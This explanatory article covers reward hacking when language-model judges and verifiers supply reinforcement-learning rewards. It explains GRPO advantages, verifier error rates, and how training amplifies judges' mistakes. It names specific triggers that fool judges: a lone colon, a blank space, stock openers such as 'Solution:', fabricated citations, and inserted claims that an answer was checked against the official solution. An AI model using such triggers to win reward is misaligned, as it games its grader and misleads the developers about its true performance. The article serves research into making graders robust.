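# How language-model judges and learned verifiers are exploited when they serve as reinforcement-learning rewards

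## How a model's verdict becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a large language model writes an answer to a prompt, a grader scores the whole answer, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a short program that compares the final result with a known solution or runs the submitted code against tests. Many other answers, such as medical explanations, essays and physics answers in free wording, can't be checked this way. Grading them requires reading the text, so developers often use a second language model as the grader.

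The judge model sometimes makes strange mistakes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some widely used models sometimes accept a lone colon as a correct solution. Such an error affects only one mark in a one-off test, but it matters more in training, because the model being trained produces thousands of answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

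The *policy* is the model being trained. A *judge* is a language model that reads an answer and returns a verdict or score for use as reward, while a *verifier* is any program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. The *training reward* is the reward the grader gives, and the *true reward* is how well the answer does what the designer wanted. *Reward hacking* means that training reward rises while true reward stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for models that exploit flaws in a learned reward without doing what the task intended. The narrower definition has the advantage that one can plot the two rewards.

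### One training step

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of graders for mathematics, discusses a geometry exercise that can serve as the prompt. The task is to find β, given that α and β are acute angles, sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The training set stores a reference answer, π/4, which the policy does not see.

The policy answers the same prompt several times, picking each word with some randomness, so a few answers reach π/4 and others go wrong. Huang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts per batch, so they needed 8,192 verdicts before the next batch. People could not grade that many answers per batch for hundreds of batches.

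The judge then grades the answers one at a time. In the set-up that Zhao and colleagues describe, it receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and returns either YES, which becomes a reward of 1, or NO, which becomes a reward of 0. The reward doesn't show how close the decision was or what in the answer determined it.

What remains is to turn rewards into changes in the policy. The usual recipe is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For a group of G answers to one prompt with rewards r₁, …, r_G, each answer gets an *advantage*:

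$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the judge accepts two of the eight answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that prompt do not change the model.

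If the judge also accepts one wrong answer, three of the eight rewards are 1, and all three accepted answers get an advantage of about +1.29. Training then reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the two right ones, and reinforces the right ones less than before. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, concludes more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

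The update itself maximizes the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated policy gives to answer i, divided by the probability that the policy gave it when generating the answer. Raising ρᵢ increases the objective when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative. Clipping removes any incentive to move the ratio much beyond 1 ± ε in a single update. The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from a frozen earlier copy of itself, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

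The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also needs a baseline for judging whether a reward is good or bad. It trains a separate *value model* to provide one, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory a value model would need but requires many samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO runs often draw far more answers per prompt because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

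Shao and colleagues describe the drift penalty as the standard way to keep a policy from over-optimizing a learned reward model, and they gave it a weight of 0.04. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used the same algorithm to train R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that popularized this style of training. Their supplement gives the settings for a related 32-billion-parameter run: 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, a penalty weight of 0.001, and a new frozen copy of the policy every 400 steps. Huang and colleagues set the weight to zero. A light penalty makes sense when the grader is reliable and the policy needs to change a lot, but with a fallible judge it also leaves the policy freer to develop behavior nobody wanted.

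### What can serve as the grader

GRPO needs a numerical reward for each answer, which can come from any source. Six kinds of grader appear in this literature.

| Grader | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | A final answer and a reference answer, or a program and its tests | Pass or fail |
| Reference-based judge | The question, the policy's answer and the correct answer | Accept or reject |
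| Reference-free judge | The question and one or more answers | A verdict, a score or a preference |
| Rubric judge | The question, the answer and a weighted list of criteria | Met or not met for each criterion, which the weights combine into a score |
| Process reward model | The question and a solution split into steps | A score for each step |
| Scalar reward model | The question and an answer | One number, on a scale learned from comparisons |

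Rule-based checkers differ in how they compare answers. Huang and colleagues tested three. The one in the training library Verl mostly matches strings, while those from Hugging Face and Alibaba's Qwen team also interpret mathematical notation, so they can recognize the same expression written in two ways.

A judge with a reference answer compares the policy's answer to it. In one prompt that Huang and colleagues used, the judge is given the reference answer and the policy's final answer, without the question, and is asked to return 1 if the two are mathematically equivalent and 0 otherwise. The prompt also specifies a 0 for nonsensical answers, such as a random string. A judge without a reference has to supply the standard itself. DeepSeek's prompt for comparing two responses, printed in Guo and colleagues' supplement, instructs the judge to write its own answer first and then look for mistakes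 in both candidates by comparing them with it. If the judge's own answer is wrong, it compares both candidates with a wrong standard.

Learned verifiers also differ in the form of their verdicts. A *generative* verifier writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning, while a *discriminative* verifier outputs only a score or a decision. This difference considerably affects how easily a policy can fool the verifier.

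With a process reward model, the advantage can vary between words in the same answer, whereas with the other graders every word normally shares one advantage. In the version that Shao and colleagues tried, the model scores each step of a solution, and a word's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of all the steps that end at or after it.

The scalar reward model is the oldest of the six in language-model training. It comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to predict which one they would prefer. It scores answers on a continuous scale, so it errs by rating an answer higher or lower than people would.

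### Two kinds of error

A verifier that accepts or rejects can fail in two directions. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty verifiers, gives the standard rates:

- the false-positive rate is the number of accepted wrong answers divided by the number of all wrong answers;
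- the false-negative rate is the number of rejected correct answers divided by the number of all correct answers.

Many papers instead report *recall*, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, which is one minus the false-negative rate. They also report *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision is the easiest of the four measures to misread, because it depends on how good the policy is as well as on the verifier.

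Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues in which a language-model verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. If half of 1,000 answers were correct, that verifier would accept about 419 right answers and 168 wrong ones. On harder problems, if only 100 of 1,000 answers were correct, the same error rates would lead it to accept about 84 right answers and 302 wrong ones, so nearly four in five of its rewards would go to mistakes. High precision on a strong policy's answers to easy questions is therefore little evidence of high precision on a weak policy's answers to hard ones.

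Calculating such rates requires knowing which verdicts are right. In practice, researchers rely on a *reference judge*, a stronger judge or a panel that checks the training judge and never supplies reward. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o after finding that it agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement). Gupta and Joshi add that the designer has to choose what counts as correct. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is a true positive if the designer cares about the number, and a false positive if the designer cares about the reasoning.

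Some false positives can do more harm in training than others, because a policy can learn from one only if a phrase, format or other feature it can produce reliably triggers the error. A false positive is *exploitable* if the policy produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Why developers moved from rules to models

In the same measurements by Cai and colleagues, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct MATH-500 answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected more correct answers and accepted some wrong ones. Since rules can be more accurate where they apply, the case for model graders depends on how the two compare as answers become more varied.

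Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of three rule-based checkers on four mathematical training sets, using answers from a strong open reasoning model. All three checkers had a precision of about 0.99 or higher on every set. Their average recall was 0.86 for Verl's string matcher, 0.92 for Qwen's checker and 0.93 for Hugging Face's. On a dataset of general-science questions, recall fell to 0.35, 0.58 and 0.47, respectively. A policy trained on that dataset with Verl's matcher would get no reward for about two thirds of its correct answers.

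The rejected answers are often clearly correct. In the geometry exercise above, a policy that writes 45° fails because the reference answer is π/4. Another policy counted the intersection points of a polygon's diagonals and wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, where the reference used the binomial symbol for the same quantity. A small reasoning model that served as judge converted the degrees to radians and accepted the first answer. Someone could write a rule for that case too, but new cases would keep appearing.

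Huang and colleagues also found that the Hugging Face checker had lower recall on answers from long-reasoning models than on those from weaker models. They attributed this to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve and that rules then misjudge. According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV* examined 226,000 rejected responses from a large mathematics dataset and found that 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because of differences in language, format or notation.

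Some of this is misconfiguration. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of a single library disagreed on about half of them. The audit also found a rule that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, so even answer matching can produce repeatable false positives.

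Rules have a reputation for precision, but it applies specifically to answer matching. Tests of computer code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong code. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether a model could recover the correct answers that the rules had rejected. They used a hybrid that sends an answer to the judge only if the rules reject it. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3 across six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the hybrid, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone, though training took about a quarter longer. A hybrid with a different judge, trained specifically for the task, raised the score on a graduate-level science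 benchmark by 3.6 points, which is consistent with the rules' lower recall there.

These gains are real, even though the judge was imperfect. On the training set for the mathematics run, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge had a precision of 0.98 over all answers. In training, however, it would decide only on answers that the rules had already rejected. Its precision on those was 0.70, meaning that three in ten of the ones it accepted were wrong.

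### Early warnings and current practice

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had already found in 2022 that a policy trained against a learned reward model eventually over-optimizes it, so the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. GRPO itself began with a learned grader. Shao and colleagues trained a reward model for their mathematics runs. Because an old reward model may no longer suit a policy that has changed, they also tried retraining it on the policy's newer answers.

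A year later, DeepSeek removed the learned grader. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, on rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format. DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models because they may lead to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero, trained with rule-based rewards alone, reasoned well but did poorly at writing and open questions. For the final R1, DeepSeek therefore added a second stage of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning problems with general prompts and used a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. Scores on mathematics and code barely moved in that stage, but scores rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality, and from 75.6 to 92.3 on the similar Arena-Hard. Both tests use a language model to choose the better of two responses. The largest gains from the model-graded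 stage were therefore on tests that a model also grades, although DeepSeek gave that grader only the final summary of each response to limit any preference for length.

DeepSeek also encountered the problem it had feared when training with the helpfulness reward model. In one run, plotted in the supplement over about 700 steps, the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Guo and colleagues attribute such cases to systematic biases in the reward model.

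Other laboratories also use model graders for reasoning. Zhao and colleagues, several of them at Tencent's AI laboratory, trained a policy on the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model, and discovered the trick answers when that run collapsed. They list ByteDance's reasoning model Seed1.5-Thinking among the systems in which a language model compares the policy's answer with a reference. By October 2026, according to Gupta and Joshi, the same style of training was spreading into medicine, science and open-ended writing, where rubrics and judges supply the reward. Controlled experiments still use much smaller models than these systems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and the policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1.

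## What judges wrongly accept: empty answers, stock phrases, length, formatting and confident wording

The easiest way to find out what a judge wrongly accepts is to give it a response that cannot be correct. Zhao and colleagues did this after their training run collapsed, with ten responses that had no content. Four were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that normally introduce a solution: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

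The experiment paired each of the ten responses with every question in five test sets, which gave about 180,000 verdicts per judge. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems, MATH has 5,000 high-school problems, and the AIME set has 933 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The other two, Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 questions) and a 5,000-question sample of NaturalReasoning, cover general knowledge and science. The judge saw the correct answer each time and was told to compare the response's final answer with it and to reject anything unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. All ten responses are wrong for every question, so the share a judge accepts is its false-positive rate, and no hand labelling is needed.

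The table gives each judge's average rate over the 50 combinations of response and test set, and its rate on the worst one. The last column gives a separate measurement, the judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary answers.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst false-positive rate | Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
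| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |

Llama-3-70B did worst on a blank space, which it accepted as the answer to 95.1% of the AIME problems. GPT-4o did worst on "Let's solve this problem step by step." on GSM8K, where it accepted a comma only 0.3% of the time. Small changes in wording also affect how often a judge is fooled. Zhao and colleagues searched a corpus of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to their own, and GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" for 36.6% of the GSM8K problems but "The solution" for only 7.6%. The search also found "Let's do this step by step.", which worked on half of the problems, so the original ten are only examples of a larger class.

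For training, the worst case is more informative than the average, because a policy can exploit a single response that the judge wrongly accepts. General-Verifier, a model built to compare answers with references, had an average false-acceptance rate of 9.7%, but on AIME it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time.

Another specialized judge, the 7-billion-parameter Multi-sub RM, did much better, averaging 1.1% with a worst rate of 11.5%. Its training labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted two thirds of the same empty responses. Multi-sub RM evidently learned its teacher's verdicts on ordinary answers without picking up this weakness. The form of the verdict may also matter. Gupta and Joshi report that in tests by Huang and colleagues, simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative verifiers were robust.

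### The same judge on different questions

False-positive rates also depend heavily on the questions, and the judges differ in which questions give them trouble. These are the averages over the ten responses, in percent:

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
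| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 almost never accepted empty responses to general-knowledge questions, but it accepted more than a quarter of them on AIME problems. o1 did worst on grade-school arithmetic and was nearly perfect on AIME. A developer who tested either judge on only one dataset could easily have concluded that it was safe.

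### Why agreement with people did not reveal the problem

Five of the authors independently graded 500 answers and took the majority verdict as correct. They could use search engines but not language models. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts closely matched the majority's, with a kappa of 0.88, but it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. General-Verifier had a much lower kappa, 0.70, and accepted far fewer empty responses.

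These results are compatible because the 500 answers were ordinary attempts at the questions. A small Qwen model wrote them under a prompt that asked for reasoning followed by a final answer, so few if any would have been a blank space or a lone heading. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which collected 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models, found that raw agreement overstates chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points. Kappa already includes that correction, so chance agreement does not explain the results. A sample of typical answers does not show how a judge treats answers that a typical solver would never write, and a policy in training can move to such answers if they are rewarded.

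### Why a judge that has the correct answer accepts a colon

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes solved the problem itself and compared the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response. If its solution matches the reference, the judge can return YES without having assessed the response. They suspect that the largest models generally tend to do this and that smaller models err for other reasons. In their account, a very small model compares text literally and so rejects a response that is only a colon, while a slightly larger one detects loose similarities in meaning but can't check the details.

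The paper partly supports this explanation with a test that left the question out of the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell to between 0% and 3% on the three mathematics sets, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, so there must be another cause there.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) provides some independent evidence that a judge's own knowledge can interfere with its use of the reference answer. When the reference answers were swapped for different ones, judges often failed to follow those that contradicted that knowledge.

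The rates by dataset fit the hypothesis less well. If a judge accepts empty responses because it has solved the problem, it should do so mostly on problems it can solve. Qwen2.5-72B and o1 fit this pattern, accepting empty responses at a higher rate on grade-school arithmetic than on AIME, but Claude Sonnet 4 did so at a higher rate on AIME. Llama-3-8B is far too weak to solve most AIME problems, yet it accepted 82.0% of the empty responses to them. Zhao and colleagues call the hypothesis preliminary and leave the mechanism to future work.

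### Newer judges

Newer models have superseded all five judges in the tables. There appears to be no published rerun of the full test on 2026 models, so it is largely unknown how often they would accept an answer that is only a colon. The closest is a small test in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026), where the most susceptible of five judges changed its verdict in 20% of cases and three never did. That test had ten cases per condition, so it could easily have missed a rare false positive.

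Recent judges still accept many answers that are wrong in more ordinary ways. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined judges' verdicts on software patches written by 35 coding agents. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40.0% of the failed patches, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. GPT-6 Sol also wrongly rejected good patches most often, at a median rate of 22.2%. All three judges were better at catching failed patches for issues that many other agents had solved. These patches were real attempts at a repair, so the figures don't show whether the same judges would accept an empty one.

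Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers. They note an exception, the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which in one test accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

### Length

Length, layout and tone are harder to test than an answer consisting only of a colon, because a longer or more confident answer may actually be better. Researchers therefore change only one of these features in an existing answer and compare the verdicts before and after. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) creates two versions of each answer, one meant to raise the score and one meant to lower it, while keeping the facts and logic fixed. In the length test, for example, a language model adds a few explanatory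 or transitional phrases.

Most of the recent measurements come from judges that choose between two answers without seeing a reference. These measurements show which answer a judge prefers, so they aren't directly comparable with the false-positive rates for empty responses.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Prasann Singhal and others on reward models that scored longer outputs higher regardless of quality. *Reliability without Validity* found a much smaller effect in newer judges. It put verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges and contrasted this with figures of 20% to 40% in the 2023 literature, though the two may not be on the same scale.

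*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used CALM, an existing collection of edited answers, to test whether length changes judges' verdicts. When the worse answer in each pair was lengthened, Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, gave the same verdict 94% of the time, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 each did so 97% of the time.

Some open models remain more susceptible to length. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of answers to grade-school problems to test whether a judge prefers a longer response to a correct one. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 94.0% of cases and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in 95.0%, but Google's smaller Gemma 4 did so in only 76.4%. Some of the errors would presumably have occurred without the extra length.

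### Formatting

Yin and colleagues tested whether formatting sways judges by having a language model rewrite a right and a wrong solution to each grade-school problem. The wrong solution received typeset equations, step headings and labels, while the right one became plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right solution in 97.6% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Gemma 4 in 91.2%. A manual check of 50 examples confirmed that the rewriting had preserved the content.

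The effect is larger when length and layout are combined. Subramanian measured this on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. GPT-5.6 without reasoning chose the right answer 92.2% of the time when the right answer was more elaborate, and 83.6% when the wrong one was. For Haiku 5.5 the figures were 85.7% and 70.7%. A second tabulation in the same paper, averaged over both orders of presentation, gives larger gaps of 11.3 points for GPT-5.6 and 19.2 for Haiku 5.5.

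Giving the judge a correct answer to compare with removed this gap. Subramanian showed this with two *decision models*, a kind of judge that returns probabilities without writing text. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, Jev 1.14 lost 12.9 points without a reference but only 0.1 with one. The much weaker Kev-4B lost 26.0 points without a reference and gained 1.9 with one. With a reference, the models only had to decide whether the final answer agreed with the correct one, so style could have little effect. Elaborate style therefore seems to be mainly a problem for judges without a reference, whereas the empty responses fooled judges that had one.

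### Confident and authoritative wording

Confident wording alone has a modest effect on judges. Yin and colleagues tested this with questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, by making the wrong answers assertive and the right ones hesitant. A wrong answer might begin by calling its claim definitively established, while the right one called its claim possible. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer in 99.0% of cases, Gemma 4 in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%.

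Invented authority fools judges far more often than confident wording does. In another version of the test, the wrong answers contained fabricated citations, institutional references and scholarly jargon, while the right answers had none. Accuracy was 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma 4, the last of which is about chance. Both versions draw on TruthfulQA, and the judges did well on the first, so they could usually tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy was 20 to 42 points lower on this version, which gives a rough estimate of how much more damage invented authority did than confident wording.

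Subramanian found the same weakness in newer judges. Adding a reference to a book or web page to the worse answer changed 27% to 33% of the verdicts of Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5. Having GPT-5.6 reason before its verdict made little difference. These figures include changes in both directions, but the judges had been right on 85% to 89% of the unaltered pairs, so there were few wrong verdicts to correct.

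In an honest answer, a source is a fair reason for more trust, but a judge without a search tool can't check whether a cited book exists. A policy can invent a citation on almost any topic, so it can easily exploit this kind of false positive during training.

Judges in these tests penalized angry or sad answers more than they rewarded cheerful ones. When the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, GPT-5.6 without reasoning and Opus 5.5 kept only 9% of their original verdicts. Opus kept 42% when the better answer sounded sad. Making the worse answer cheerful left at least 91% of verdicts unchanged. To check that the rewriting had not damaged the content, Subramanian had two models compare every rewrite with its original. Excluding the doubtful rewrites changed the results by a few points at most.

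Whether this penalty is an error depends on what the designer wants to reward, since a helpful assistant probably shouldn't sound furious. It is also less likely than fake citations to lead to reward hacking, because a policy can avoid the penalty by staying calm, but a calm tone won't make its wrong answers look much better than other calm answers.

These judges can detect bad reasoning, even though they give too much weight to made-up sources. CALM also includes pairs in which fallacious reasoning has been added to the better answer, so a good judge should change its verdict. Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 did so in 89% to 97% of cases.

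### Self-praise

The simplest self-praise is a claim to be right. In 300 pairs, Subramanian added a sentence to the wrong answer stating that the writer had checked every step against the official solution and found it fully correct. This reversed 5.0% of Haiku 5.5's previously correct verdicts, 1.1% of Opus 5.5's and 0.4% of GPT-5.6's. All the judges were prompted to ignore claims about grading, so the rates might be higher without that instruction.

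Weaker judges were more easily persuaded. The claim also reversed more of Kev-4B's verdicts when the model scored each answer separately (25.3%) than when it compared two answers directly (9.8%). GRPO often uses separate scores, so the higher figure may be closer to what a policy would encounter in training. However, separate scoring roughly halved the same model's preference for elaborate style on RM-Bench.

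### Process reward models and the rephrasing test

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, seem to be little affected by wording. Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword solutions, lengthen or shorten them, or reorder statements within a step, and then checked that the mathematics was the same. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which give scores between 0 and 1. None of these edits changed either model's average score by more than 0.04.

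Substantive errors affected scores less consistently. When the edit inserted an unfounded assumption into the reasoning, the Qwen model's average score fell by 0.78 but the Skywork model's by only 0.15. A grader can thus correctly ignore superficial changes and still miss a flaw in the argument.

Other superficial edits do affect scores. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 chains of reasoning, using edits that don't change whether the solution is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most vulnerable to step inflation (adding extra steps to the solution), with an inflation rate of 47.6%. A model that resists extra words within a step evidently won't always resist extra steps. Changing how confident a solution sounded also distorted the relationship between scores and correctness.

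All of these edits start from solutions that were not optimized for the grader. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published verifier error rates come from such fixed sets of outputs. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also reworded answers from a policy already trained with a process reward model. They trained this 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the only reward.

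On problems from AIME 2025, the original policy's answers had an average score of 0.246, and the trained policy's answers scored 0.641. The researchers then rephrased the trained policy's answers without changing the mathematics. If the higher score had come from better reasoning, it should have survived. Instead it dropped to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%.$$

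The policy never solved more than about 4% of its training problems, so much of the 57% that survived the rewording may come from elaborate but flawed reasoning that the grader also overrated, rather than from better mathematics.

Rewording lowered the scores of the trained policy's answers by 0.169, but in the earlier test it lowered those of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02. This is probably because training had moved the policy towards phrasings that this grader overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom contain. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier test used the 7-billion-parameter version of the Skywork model, and the smaller version used here may be more sensitive to wording.

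## How reinforcement learning finds and spreads a judge's errors

During training, a policy writes so many answers that even rare triggers for a judge's mistakes turn up. Huang and colleagues used batches of 8,192 answers, so a phrase that occurs in one answer in a thousand would appear about eight times per batch. How strongly training reinforces the phrase then depends on how the judge grades the other answers to the same prompt.

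### The same mistake on a hard prompt and an easy one

Suppose all eight answers to a hard prompt are wrong and the judge accepts one of them. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so GRPO gives the accepted answer an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other seven about −0.38. On an easier prompt, suppose six answers are correct and the judge also accepts one of the two wrong ones. Seven of the eight rewards are then 1, and all seven accepted answers, including the wrong one, get an advantage of about +0.38.

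In general, if the judge accepts k of the G answers in a group, each accepted answer gets

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

The same mistake therefore counts seven times as much on the hard prompt, so the model learns the error fastest from hard prompts. Training also reinforces six correct solutions on the easy prompt, while on the hard one it rewards only the mistake.

The factor of seven remains even without dividing by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that skips this division, and there the two advantages are 0.875 and 0.125. Some algorithms favor rare successes even more. Maximum Likelihood RL (MaxRL) weights accepted answers by (G − k)/k, without the square root, so the mistake would count 49 times as much on the hard prompt. Budianu and Bejar point out in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* that a single mislabeled success on a hard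 prompt then gets the largest possible weight.

As the trick spreads, each answer that contains it gets a smaller advantage. When four of the eight wrong answers contain it, each of those four gets an advantage of +1. When all eight do, every advantage is zero, and the policy can no longer learn anything from the prompt, including how to solve the problem.

### Random errors and the factor J

The effect of a judge's errors over a whole run depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. An error is *systematic* if its probability also depends on some other property of the question or answer, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones, because rewording an answer without changing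 its correctness doesn't make a random error more or less likely.

The effect of random errors follows from the two error rates. Let f₊ be the false-positive rate, f₋ the false-negative rate, and c the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are correct. A correct answer earns 1 − f₋ on average and a wrong one earns f₊, so the average reward over all answers is f₊ + (1 − f₊ − f₋)c. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which on average leaves

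$$\text{correct: } J(1-c),\qquad \text{wrong: } -Jc,\qquad\text{where } J=1-f_+-f_-.$$

With a perfect verifier these would be 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply both by J, which statisticians call Youden's index.

The error rates on MATH-500 from the first section give J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 ≈ 0.90 for the rule-based checker and J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 ≈ 0.50 for the language-model verifier. If all the errors were random, the language-model verifier's verdicts would push the policy towards correct answers about half as strongly as perfect verdicts.

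That estimate is too high on hard problems, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. According to *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ. When half of the answers are correct, the language-model verifier produces 51% of the gap that a perfect verifier would. When only one in ten is correct, its many false positives increase σ and it produces 31%, while the rule-based checker produces 94%.

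Rad and colleagues use this gap to predict how the share p of wrong answers changes during training. In the simplest version, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the rate of change is

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate. Only J can change the sign. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors merely slow this down. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. The title of the paper refers to the claim that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

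To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. They graded the programs with unit tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs after 1,410 training steps.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
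|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped, so it is less clear whether they would eventually have caught up.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This fits the gap J/σ at the policy's starting accuracy of 12.8%, which is about 2.3 times larger with only false negatives than with only false positives. The theory's formula for late training suggests the opposite, since it predicts the fastest convergence when there are no false negatives, but this policy was far from that stage.

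### Where experiments depart from the prediction

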